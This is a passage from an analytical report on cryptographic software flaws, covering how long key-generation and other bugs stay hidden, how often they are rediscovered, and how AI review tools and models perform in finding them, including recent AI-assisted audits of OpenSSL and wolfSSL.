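| Netscape | Late 1994 | September 1995 | Under 1 year | Two doctoral students |
| Debian OpenSSL | September 2006 | May 2008 | 20 months | Luciano Bello |
| Infineon RSA (ROCA) | 2012 or earlier | October 2017 | About 5 years or more | University researchers |
| Coldcard | March 2021 | July 2026 | 5 years 4 months | Block and others, after thefts |
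| Trust Wallet, older flaw | 2018 | January 2024 | 5 to 6 years | SECBIT, after thefts |
| PuTTY | February 2017 | April 2024 | 7 years 2 months | Researchers testing 24 programs |
| CompleteFTP | December 2016 | 2026 | Over 9 years | Hanno Böck and Trail of Bits |
| CryptoJS (Ill Bloom) | 2014 | July 2026 | About 12 years | Coinspect, probably after thefts |
| Infineon ECDSA (EUCLEAK) | About 2010 | September 2024 | About 14 years | NinjaLab |
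| GnuPG and Libgcrypt | 1998 | August 2016 | 18 years | University researchers |

The median lag is about five and a half years, or up to seven if Infineon's RSA code is much older than 2012.

The table includes only flaws that someone has found, so it omits the ones that take longest to find. It therefore doesn't show that a flaw introduced today has an even chance of surfacing within six years. Suppose 100 products each acquired a flaw in 2010 and researchers have since found 20 of those flaws, with a median lag of six years. The other 80 have already lasted 16 years, so the median for all 100 must be more than 16. Recent flaws also skew the table toward short lags, because a flaw that first shipped in 2023 can appear only if someone found it within about three years.

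Publicity has the opposite effect, because an 18-year-old flaw attracts more attention than one caught after 18 days, and developers who quickly catch their own mistakes may not announce them. Eleven well-known cases are too few to tell which effect is larger.

### Lifetimes across whole projects

Studying all of a project's recorded flaws avoids the bias towards famous cases. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how long flaws stayed in 11 free and open-source projects before developers fixed them. The average was four years, according to *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, a notice from their university, TU Darmstadt. It was about two years for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL.

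If OpenSSL's flaws surfaced at a constant rate and lasted seven years on average, about 24% would last more than ten years and about 8% more than 18. On that assumption, a flaw that lasted 18 years, as GnuPG's did, would be unusual but not extraordinary.

The abstract of *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* reports no statistically significant difference in how long different types of flaw last within a project. Cryptographic mistakes might still last longer than others, since they cause no crashes. The finding is only weak evidence against this because the study could include only flaws that someone had found, and for a rare type, only a large difference would be statistically significant.

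The flaws that developers fixed also got older over the years, partly because the code itself was ageing. Fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of unusual input and watch for crashes, had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory errors, the kind of flaw they are best at finding. But the average age of fixed flaws is a poor way to judge automated tools, including AI review, because a better tool can raise that average at first by finding old flaws that earlier methods missed.

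### Where cryptographic mistakes occur

In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues examined 269 cryptographic flaws added to the CVE database, the main public register of software flaws, between January 2011 and May 2014. They found that 83% were in applications that misused a cryptographic library, while 17% were in the libraries themselves, often with devastating consequences.

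The CryptoJS case fits this finding, since the danger was in the apps that used its generator to create recovery phrases. A reviewer can quickly list the major libraries, but nobody has a complete list of the applications that call them. Even a perfect audit of every library could leave most of the hidden flaws undiscovered.

Cryptographic mistakes are also a minority of the flaws in cryptographic libraries. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing and Specter (2021) collected records of flaws in eight widely used libraries from the US National Vulnerability Database and the projects' repositories and mailing lists. They classed 27.2% of the flaws as cryptographic and 37.2% as memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. More complex libraries tended to have more flaws.

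Both percentages cover only flaws that people have found, and memory errors are easier to find because they often crash the program. Cryptographic flaws could therefore well make up more than 27.2% of those still undiscovered. Key-generation flaws are only part of that share, but a few of them can still do great damage. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner point out in *Cryptography in the Wild*, a later version of the study, that a flaw in any one of a few open-source libraries could compromise a significant percentage of web traffic.

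*Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), by an analyst who reads security advisories for the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes another pattern, in which the mathematics was sound but the code skipped a check. Someone who knows that the check should be there can often see from the source code that it is missing.

### Whether the old flaws run out

If people keep finding and fixing flaws in code that changes little, they should eventually find fewer. In their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited its code for years. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and separated the flaws present at the start from those introduced later.

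Of the flaws reported during the study, 62% were already in the code when it began. The study found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code. This suggests that much of the improvement came from fixing old mistakes.

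In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out from his data that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. If so, the number of flaws left barely falls, and much of the money spent on finding them is wasted.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla's failure to detect a decline does not rule one out, and OpenBSD had received unusually close attention. A fall in reports can also mean either that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking.

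AI review has greatly increased the amount of searching for flaws. In the survey *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), from NIST and two universities, analysed 304,028 CVE records published between 2018 and October 2026. There were 2.3 times as many records in 2026 as in 2025. Among software for which the researchers could date the faulty code, including Windows, the Linux kernel and many open-source packages, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old rose to between 6 and 11 times the 2025 level.

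Old flaws therefore make up a growing share of the flaws people find, as would be expected if better tools were finding ones that earlier reviewers had missed. The link to AI is partly an inference. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder, though finders don't have to name their tools.

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has reviewed the existing code. As of October 2026, Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of that, because the number of records was still rising. But it could be rising at this stage whether the backlog will last for decades or be nearly cleared in two years. Their figures also cover all kinds of software flaws, so the trend for cryptographic code could differ.

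### How often two people find the same flaw

Before AI review became common, the two main estimates of rediscovery were published in 2017 and differed by a factor of two or more. The lower one came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND had rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and builds attack tools from them. The data covered more than 200 such tools from 2002 to 2016, each based on a flaw that had no public fix when the group acquired it.

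Other people found and made public a median of 0.87% of the flaws in the collection over periods of 90 days, and 5.76% over periods of a year. When all 14 years were treated as one period, the share was 40%.

The group's flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. These figures leave out the time before the group found each flaw, so the full detection lags were longer. No feature tested, such as whether the source code was public, reliably predicted whether a flaw would last a long or short time, though only 127 flaws had usable dates.

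In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used developers' own records to count the flaws that at least two separate parties had reported. They included only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also included flaws of medium severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
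| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These revised figures exclude some duplicates in the first version that came from the same person twice or from Google's automatic testing system. Removing them lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. In the first version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might explain up to a third of the unknown flaws that attackers were using each year. They dropped that calculation because nobody outside the government knows what it holds.

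The gap between the studies is largely due to who found the flaws. People who report flaws for credit or a bounty often search the same popular products with similar tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. RAND compared the flaws found by a private group with those found by everyone else. That group chose flaws for their usefulness in attacks and may have used different techniques. Herr and colleagues also counted reports only until the developer released a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report.

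Some of those may not have been fully independent, because researchers who learn that someone has found a flaw in a component often look there too. This would raise the estimate, while missing records would lower it.

Missing records probably affected OpenSSL most. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. For other flaws, Herr and colleagues had to infer from the wording of the credits whether discoveries were independent. They treated two names joined by "&" as separate discoveries and two joined by "and" as a collaboration. The 3.5% rate, the only one of these figures for a cryptographic library, is therefore based on two cases and an uncertain reading of the credits.

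RAND's figures are closer to the case of a thief who keeps a wallet flaw secret and wonders how soon someone else will expose it. But most of the flaws in RAND's data were probably useful for taking over computers, and no comparable dataset exists for privately held flaws that make keys guessable. Herr and colleagues thought the US National Security Agency, with its emphasis on mathematics, might hold far more cryptographic flaws than a random sample would contain.

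### Rediscovery in the period of AI review

Recent evidence from Linux points to much more overlap between the flaws that separate searches find. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that Linux 7.4 updated its guide to reporting security flaws and added rules for those found with AI. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that reports of AI-found flaws now go through the public process, with no period of secrecy. AI tools find the same flaws so quickly that keeping a report secret mainly delays the repair.

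The rule reflects the maintainers' experience, and they gave no rediscovery rate for it. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, whose security model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of them were already under public discussion. If other people had found those flaws independently, the overlap was well above the 12.7% of 2017. The comparison is rough because discussing a flaw in public is not the same as reporting it separately.

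A small experiment found much less overlap. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws that had already become public in connection with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18 and Kimi K2 in none. The models suggested many other problems, but usually not the one the testers were looking for.

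Both results make sense if rediscovery depends on how many people are searching. A single run will probably miss a given flaw, but so many people run models on the Linux kernel that several may still find it. Far fewer people search an obscure wallet or file-transfer program, so the Linux figure could greatly overstate the chance that two people would find the same weak key generator there.

### Estimating a backlog from overlapping audits

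Ablon and Bogart gave two possible explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or they may be very hard to find. Two complete audits of the same code can help distinguish between these explanations, by a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

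Suppose one audit finds 30 flaws and another, working independently, finds 20, of which 5 also appear on the first list. The second audit found 5 of the 30 flaws that were already known, or one in six. If it found one in six of all the flaws, its 20 findings imply about 120 in total. In general,

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the audits found and m is the number in common. The audits in this invented example found 45 different flaws between them, so about 75 would remain.

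A small overlap makes the estimate very uncertain. It would be 200 with 3 flaws in common and 75 with 8. The auditors also have to examine the same version of the code and agree on what counts as a flaw. False alarms that appear on only one list inflate the estimate.

The most doubtful assumption is that the audits are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If only 40 of the 120 flaws are easy and neither audit can find the rest, the audits could still find 30 and 20. The second audit would then have found half of the easy flaws, so it should have found about 15 of the first audit's 30. The formula would give 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, which is the number of easy flaws and leaves out the other 80.

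Language models with similar training are likely to cause this problem. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 real flaws that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. The flaws came from eight projects, including OpenSSL, GnuTLS and curl. Each model had four attempts and was told which files to examine. When the models also received a short generated briefing about the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

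The ten models each scored between 38 and 65 out of 95. If their successes and failures had been independent, fewer than one flaw would be expected to be found by all ten, and fewer than one to be missed by all ten. But all ten missed 11 flaws, nine of them in code written in C, the language of many cryptographic libraries. The 11 included subtle mistakes in how curl checks certificates.

This test can also be used to check the overlap method, because it is known to contain at least 95 flaws. The two weakest models found 40 and 38 flaws, including 21 that every model found. Since they had at least those 21 in common, the formula gives an estimate of at most 40 × 38 / 21, or about 72. The estimate is about a quarter too low because both models missed the same difficult flaws.

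The bias may be smaller between products from different companies, because all ten models worked inside the same program with the same instructions, which could have made their results more alike. AISLE also built the test itself, from flaws that an AI system had already found, so the test cannot measure how many flaws AI misses altogether. Using different models helped somewhat. One attempt each by the four best models found 68 flaws on average, while four attempts by the best model found 65. All ten models together found 84.

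The overlap method can also overestimate how many flaws remain. If two teams divide the code between them, or one avoids flaws that the other has already reported, their findings will overlap little even when few flaws remain. Human reviewers, too, can share blind spots, as the 15 reviews of Coldcard showed.

Researchers could estimate more reliably how many flaws remain by comparing the findings of methods that fail for different reasons, such as AI review of the source code and laboratory tests of the finished program. They could also plant known flaws in a private copy of the code and measure how many each audit catches. Either way, the auditors would have to publish complete lists of their findings, including flaws that others had already reported.

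### The missing estimate for key-generation flaws

Nobody has published an estimate of how many key-generation flaws remain in software now in use. The large studies group these flaws with other cryptographic mistakes or with security flaws of all kinds. The known cases can't be scaled up into a total because there are too few of them, and which cases are known depends too much on publicity.

The flaws in the table at the start of this section do give a minimum number of hidden flaws for past years. At the start of 2022, six of the eleven existed but were not yet public: Coldcard, CryptoJS, CompleteFTP, PuTTY, EUCLEAK and the older Trust Wallet flaw. All but PuTTY and EUCLEAK made keys or seeds guessable. LuBian would be a seventh if weak keys explain its loss. The same count for today will rise as more flaws become public.

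## Tests of AI models on cryptographic code

How much AI review could reduce the backlog of hidden flaws depends on the share it finds, which researchers can measure only with flaws they already know about. They give a model old or deliberately flawed code and count how often it finds the flaw. That count means little without the number of false alarms and the cost, and few published tests on cryptographic code include both.

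### Explaining flaws in short pieces of code

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *CRYPTOSCOPE*, collected 92 flawed pieces of cryptographic code in 11 programming languages. Of these, 57% came from real vulnerabilities in the CVE database and 30% from hacking competition puzzles. The researchers wrote the rest, deliberately breaking cryptographic standards. Their tool, CryptoScope, has a language model summarise the code, check it against a description of the algorithm and look up related material in a library of more than 12,000 entries before it gives a verdict.

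All six models gave better answers with the tool than without it. The main score rose from 80.7 to 90.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 53.9 to 69.4 for the weaker GLM-4-Flash. Without the library of related material, GLM-4-Flash reached only 56.2, which suggests that its main weakness was a lack of knowledge about cryptography. Current models probably need such help less.

A score of 90 measures how relevant, informative and logical CryptoScope's explanations were, not the share of flaws it found. Every sample contained a flaw, so the test does not measure how often the tool would flag sound code. The library also included write-ups of 298 competition puzzles, and Li and colleagues do not report checking whether any of these were in the test.

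They then ran CryptoScope on 20 open-source projects and found nine previously undisclosed flaws. One program generated weak primes, and two that make random strings or passwords had modulo bias, which arises when a program reduces a random number to a smaller range by taking a remainder. Suppose a program uses a random byte, which has 256 possible values, to pick one of 62 letters and digits. Eight of the characters then correspond to five byte values each, and the other 54 to four each. This lowers a password's min-entropy by less than a third of a bit per character, so such a flaw is much milder than the ones that emptied wallets.

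### Debugging with a failing test

In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, Valsorda describes using Anthropic's coding agent on his new implementation of ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. His program rejected every valid signature, and he had given up for the day after half an hour of searching. Claude Code found within minutes that the cause was a step the code performed twice. Valsorda then restored two bugs he had already fixed, and Claude Code found both. He discloses that Anthropic had given him a free subscription.

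Each of the three bugs made a test fail, so the model had evidence that something was wrong and could confirm a repair by rerunning the test. A weak seed doesn't make ordinary tests fail, so a reviewer can't use them to detect the flaw or confirm a repair.

Anthropic's October 2026 work on tracing the origin of the seeds behind the NIST elliptic curves is related, but it did not test code review. Those seeds are public constants in a standard, unlike the secret seeds from which a wallet derives its keys.

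### Finding published flaws again

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes an attempt to use GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws that Anthropic said Claude Mythos had found. Two of the five targets were cryptographic libraries, Botan and wolfSSL. For each file, the model first planned how to divide the code into sections, and then a separate agent examined each one.

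Both models found the Botan flaw in all three runs. Botan trusted a certificate if its name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one, without checking that the two certificates were the same. Neither model fully identified the wolfSSL flaw in three runs. The best attempt found the right function and noticed that it never checked the length of a hash, but the real flaw was that wolfSSL did not check whether the hash method suited the key. A maintainer who fixed only what the model reported could have left the dangerous mistake in place.

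Vidoc chose the files, so the models did not have to find the relevant ones in the library. The published instruction for Botan also named a second file that the model could check to confirm a possible flaw. Vidoc argues that the workflow around the model matters more than the choice of model, a conclusion that favours its business because it sells a product for this kind of review. It did publish the number of attempts, the partial failures and some of the prompts.

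### Searching a whole library

Two studies came closer to a real audit. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran four AI review systems on a version of wolfSSL containing 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. Their own system, built at IBM, uses rules derived from past flaws to choose which parts of the code a model examines.

| System | Model | Flaws found, out of 64 |
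|---|---|---|
| IBM's system | GPT-5 mini | 33 (52%) |
| OpenAI's Codex security scan | GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's reference system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's system | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |

All the systems together, including a second version of IBM's that used a different model, found 43 flaws and missed 21. The true number found may be lower, because the researchers counted a success whenever a system named the right function, even if it described a different problem there. IBM's two versions reported 103 and 70 findings. About two-thirds of the 103 matched no disclosed flaw. These could be false alarms or real but undisclosed flaws.

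One flaw that every system missed was a reused nonce. IBM's rules check for a dangerous operation at one place in the code, but a reviewer can spot a reused nonce only by following several encryptions in a row. Wu and colleagues also say that their system doesn't cover configuration errors, the kind of mistake that caused Coldcard's weak seeds.

In *Chai*, Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two models on two wolfSSL flaws that the researchers had just discovered, so the flaws are very unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Both flaws made wolfSSL accept certificates it should have rejected. The researchers asked each model to find a certificate-validation flaw, running it ten times without a hint, ten times with the name of the faulty file, and ten times with a hint about a commit (a recorded change to the code).

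| Hint | Claude Opus 4.8, easier flaw | Claude Opus 4.8, harder flaw | GPT-5.5, either flaw | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $2.15 and $3.83 |
| File | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $6.22 and $2.60 |
| Commit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $3.90 and $3.22 |

The paper reports seven successes without a hint in its text but ten in its table. Either way, the hints did not clearly help, and the one about a commit may have distracted Claude from the flaw.

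Claude found the harder flaw in one of 30 runs, which together cost about $123. GPT-5.5 found nothing in 30 runs. If its chance of success were 10% per run, it would fail 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so its real chance was probably lower. Someone determined to find such a flaw could easily afford hundreds of runs, but would then have to recognise the one correct report among the rest.

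### False alarms and inconsistent results

Asking more models for their opinion is an unreliable way to weed out false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a supposed flaw in OpenSSL that more than 80 AI agents endorsed, including ten assigned to review it. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. In a different project, the reviewing agents unanimously rejected a flaw that later proved real. Agarwal's full procedure, in which some agents try to refute what others have found, eliminated about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws across seven targets.

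A suspected weak key generator also calls for an experiment, such as building the program and checking which function supplies the random bytes.

Results also vary between identical runs. Wu and colleagues ran their system ten times on Pillow, an image-processing library, with the same model and settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspect places in the code. Together, the runs reported 243 different places, but only 56 appeared in all ten.

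More runs help only if the faulty code reaches the model. The tested version of Pillow contained 21 flaws that later became public, but the system's rules and filters excluded 16 of them before the model started work. The model found four of the other five over ten runs, though typically only one per run.

### Small and open-weight models

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them privately, which suits both thieves and companies that keep their code secret. A maker of secure chips, for example, could use one to review its library without sending the source code to an outside service.

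Nohl's *Beyond Fable* reports a test of AI code review by the security company SRLabs. A Qwen model running on a laptop, using only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, reported 49 problems in a financial web application, compared with 43 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a voting application, it reported 34 and Claude reported 26. These counts include false alarms, and neither application tests skill with cryptographic code. The Qwen model also needed a larger model to divide the work into small steps, although the larger model saw only file names and similar information, not the source code.

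In *System Over Model*, Fort tested six small or inexpensive models on an OpenSSL flaw that his company, AISLE, had discovered. The models found it in 11 of 18 runs. Fort chose this flaw because the models detected it most reliably, and he expected them to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found. His scanner examines each file separately, with text searches of the rest of the code, and its instructions focus on memory errors. The scanner would be poorly suited to finding a generator that one file calls and another supplies.

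Models found a flaw less reliably when they had to read more code. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system when they received the relevant code. When Fort's six models had to search the whole file, they found it in 13 of 18 runs. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar then ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The models seemed to miss the flaw at first and found it on a second attempt, but with so many false alarms that a reader could easily have overlooked it.

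Older small models did much worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) describes three that reported licences and comments as errors. They also flagged Python's standard constant for Monday as a secret left in the code.

Open-weight models have improved quickly since then. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, released in August 2026, was nearly as good as Claude Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Exploiting known flaws is a different skill from noticing a weak random number generator, but the result gives little reason to expect that restricting the best commercial models would keep attackers from using AI review for long.

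### What a scan costs

| Job | Cost of using the models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One file | Under $30 | Vidoc Security |
| One search of wolfSSL for a certificate flaw | $2 to $6 on average | Villa and colleagues |
| OpenSSL | $442.66 | *OpenAnt* (2026) |
| Pillow, with a small model | About $161 | Wu and colleagues |
| Pillow, with GPT-5.5 | About $900 | Wu and colleagues |
| Two operating-system kernels and several tests, with small models | Under $100 | Fort |

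The prices differ so much because the systems do different amounts of work. OpenSSL has more than 3,400 source files, so at Vidoc's upper limit of $30 a file, a complete scan would cost about $100,000. Running OpenAnt cost less than 0.5% of that, partly because it left out code that it classed as unreachable. Analysing every function it extracted from the eight projects in its evaluation would have cost about $23,700.

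Filters that select only code that outside input can reach may miss flaws in key generation. They make sense for the many security flaws that an attacker exploits by sending the program harmful input. But an attacker who guesses a weak seed doesn't have to send the program anything, so such a filter could easily discard the code that generated the seed.

A larger model is not always worth its price. On Pillow, one run of the small model reported 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 reported, which is about the overlap between two runs of the small model. But each model only had to judge whether a particular place broke a particular rule, so the result may not carry over to a broader task such as following random numbers through several libraries.

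These figures leave out the human work. Villa and colleagues needed two to five hours to check and write up each flaw for the maintainers. At $100 an hour, one report would cost $200 to $500, about as much as the entire OpenSSL scan.

### How test conditions affect the results

As in the Coldcard case, when a model finds a known flaw, the flaw may have been in its training data or the prompt may have hinted at it. Villa and colleagues avoided the first problem by using new flaws, but they still told the models what kind of flaw to look for.

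Failures often go unpublished. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic reported that outside experts agreed with Mythos's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but did not report how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. A company that tests a model on many flaws and reports only the best results can make it look much more dependable than it is.

However, some tests may underestimate what AI review can find. CryptoScope used models much less capable than those of late 2026, and a user can run a model many more times than most researchers do.

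### Comparison with older tools

Programmers already have several automated ways to look for mistakes in cryptographic code. Test vectors are fixed inputs with known correct results, many of them chosen to trigger common errors. Google's Project Wycheproof, the best-known collection, has helped uncover more than 40 bugs, according to Li and colleagues. Differential testing runs the same input through several libraries and compares their outputs for differences. Static analysis searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it, and formal verification proves mathematically that code meets a written specification.

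| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test vectors | Wrong answers to known difficult inputs, such as accepting a forged signature | Mistakes that no listed input triggers |
| Fuzzing | Crashes and memory errors | Wrong behaviour that causes no crash |
| Differential testing | Inputs that one library accepts and others reject | Mistakes that all the libraries share |
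| Static analysis | Patterns for which someone has written a rule | Flaws that depend on distant code or build settings |
| Formal verification | Any departure from the specification in the code it covers | Errors in the specification or its assumptions |
| AI review | Some flaws that require understanding what the code is for | Flaws outside the code it reads, and others at random |

Static analysis can perform poorly when its rules do not fit the task. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, ran the widely used analyser CodeQL on 56 encryption programs. It raised two alerts, both false alarms about a nonce that was initially set to zeros but filled with random bytes before use. It missed a program that reused a nonce, which was caught by a small analyser the researchers had written for such mistakes.

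AI can also make the older tools more effective. Chai, built by Villa and colleagues, uses a model to generate unusual certificates and then compares how different libraries respond. With 1,500 certificates, at a cost of $52.50, it found 147 distinct patterns of disagreement between libraries. The strongest earlier tool found 73 with about 500,000 certificates. Researchers can reproduce the disagreements, so they do not have to rely on the model's judgement alone.

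If a program uses the wrong random number generator behind a correct interface, all of these methods can miss it. The code that makes a key requests 32 random bytes and receives 32 bytes that look random. Test vectors replace the generator's output with fixed values, and fuzzing doesn't cause a crash. Comparing two products does not help, because sound generators should give different outputs. A static analyser would need a rule about which generator may supply keys, and would have to apply it with the same settings as the released program. A formal proof usually assumes good random input, which is false here.

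A language model has one advantage here because it can read the comments and documentation, work out that the developers meant to use the hardware generator, and notice that the finished program uses another. It needs the whole build to do this, including submodules and settings. None of the tests described here used a weak generator hidden in a complete product, so they don't measure how often models would detect a flaw like Coldcard's.

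### Flaws in code that AI writes

Language models also write cryptographic code, and their mistakes can add to the backlog of flaws. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 Python programming tasks, each worded in three versions with bad, good or no security advice. Depending on the model, between 56% and 89% of the programs had at least one flaw. Good advice lowered the overall rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%, as the models often avoided the mistake it mentioned but made a different one.

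Code from both commercial and open models often had errors with random numbers. The study's definition of weak randomness includes making keys with Python's ordinary random number generator, which is essentially the mistake in CryptoJS's JavaScript code. But the overall percentages overstate the danger, because they also count lesser problems, such as code that makes it hard to switch to another signature method. GPT-4o graded the programs and was about 86% accurate on the 210 that the researchers checked.

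Elsayed and colleagues found fewer serious mistakes in Rust, a language with strict automatic checks. Three older models wrote 240 encryption programs, but only 56 compiled. The researchers' analyser flagged 32 of those, all for handling errors in a way that could crash the program. Two programs had critical flaws, a reused nonce and a key written directly into the code. None used a weak random number generator, possibly because code that calls these Rust libraries usually gets random bytes from the operating system's secure generator.

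## AI audits of cryptographic software in use

Tests on known flaws measure how often a model succeeds, but finding new flaws requires auditing released software. Audits of OpenSSL are the best documented because the project publishes each flaw's severity and affected versions, and usually the finder's name. Since September 2025, AI companies and people using their models have reported more than 30 flaws in OpenSSL, some dating from the 1990s. None of the reported flaws involved random numbers or key generation.

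### AISLE's finds in OpenSSL

AISLE, which sells AI code review, began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* counts 20 previously unknown flaws that AISLE found in three consecutive releases.

| Release | Flaws fixed | Found by AISLE | OpenSSL's ratings of AISLE's finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 | 2 Moderate, 1 Low |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low |
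| April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 5 Low |

Outsiders can check these totals. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* names AISLE's researchers as finders, and AISLE quotes Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, as confirming that the company disclosed all 12 flaws fixed in January. The January release notes, which appear in Adaptiva's *Patches for OpenSSL x86 EXE*, also credit a researcher at another company, Metadust, with one of them. Outsiders can't as easily check how much of the work the AI did by itself, because OpenSSL credits people and seldom mentions their tools. AISLE's announcements don't give the cost or the number of false alarms.

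Three of the 12 January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, so they had lasted longer than any of the eleven flaws whose detection lags are compared above. If flaws were discovered at a constant rate and lasted seven years on average, as OpenSSL's do, only about 3% would last more than 25 years. The January share was 25%, which fits the surge in reports of old flaws that Lbath and colleagues found. All three must have been memory errors or crashes, because the two cryptographic flaws in that release involved methods that did not exist in 2000.

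AISLE's system also wrote the fixes that OpenSSL accepted for 10 of the 20 flaws. OpenSSL's developers now run the system on proposed code changes, and AISLE reports that it caught six more mistakes before they reached a release.

AISLE argued that its five finds in the April release, against one by Anthropic, showed that a system combining several models could beat a single powerful model. In the next release, Anthropic's Alex Gaynor reported seven flaws and AISLE's researchers reported two. Neither result is a good measure of ability, because the companies have not published how long each team searched or what it was looking for.

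### The cryptographic flaws of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 OpenSSL (2026) disclosed 18 flaws, rating one High, five Moderate and 12 Low. Eleven could crash a program, corrupt its memory or exhaust its resources. The other seven broke a cryptographic guarantee. Gaynor had reported all seven, though someone else had reported two of them first.

| Mistake | Possible result | Severity | Other reports |
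|---|---|---|---|
| AES-OCB encryption ignored the nonce when a program used one particular function | Messages leak, and forged ones pass | Moderate | 0 |
| The code for CMS, a format for encrypted email, accepted unsuitable settings | Forged messages pass | Moderate | 3 |
| Key files could specify a one-byte key for their own integrity check | A forged file passes one time in 256 | Low | 1 |
| Two decryption functions gave away information through their errors and output | An outsider decrypts messages or signs with the victim's key | Low | 0 |
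| A typo disabled most of the check on a new root certificate | A program trusts a false root | Low | 0 |
| A check on a key exchange relied on a number supplied by the other party | The other party learns the private key | Low | 0 |
| Two encryption modes skipped a check on empty messages | Forged empty messages pass | Low | 0 |

Gaynor reported all seven on 16 and 17 April, which suggests that they came from a single review. OpenSSL does not mention AI in connection with them, but it does credit the High-severity memory error to Thai Duong of the security company Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Fort thought Gaynor had probably used Claude Mythos for an earlier discovery.

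The AES-OCB flaw is the closest of the seven to the nonce failures in PuTTY and Android. AES-OCB needs a new nonce for every message. When a program called EVP_Cipher(), OpenSSL silently discarded the program's nonce and used the same one for every message under a given key. Messages would still have decrypted correctly through the same function, so users would not have noticed the flaw. A known-answer test through that function should have exposed it.

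Probably few programs were at risk. OpenSSL's documentation advises against using EVP_Cipher(), and web connections do not use AES-OCB. Most of the other six flaws also needed an unusual setup, which is why OpenSSL rated them Low even though one of them could reveal a private key.

Six of the seven cryptographic mistakes affect only OpenSSL 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions, so most were less than five years old. The seventh, in the decryption functions, is related to flaws in older versions that OpenSSL says it cannot properly fix without breaking existing programs. By contrast, at least five of the 11 memory and crash flaws also affect version 1.0.2, from 2015. Programmers had therefore been adding new flaws while older ones remained undiscovered.

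### What kinds of flaws the audits found

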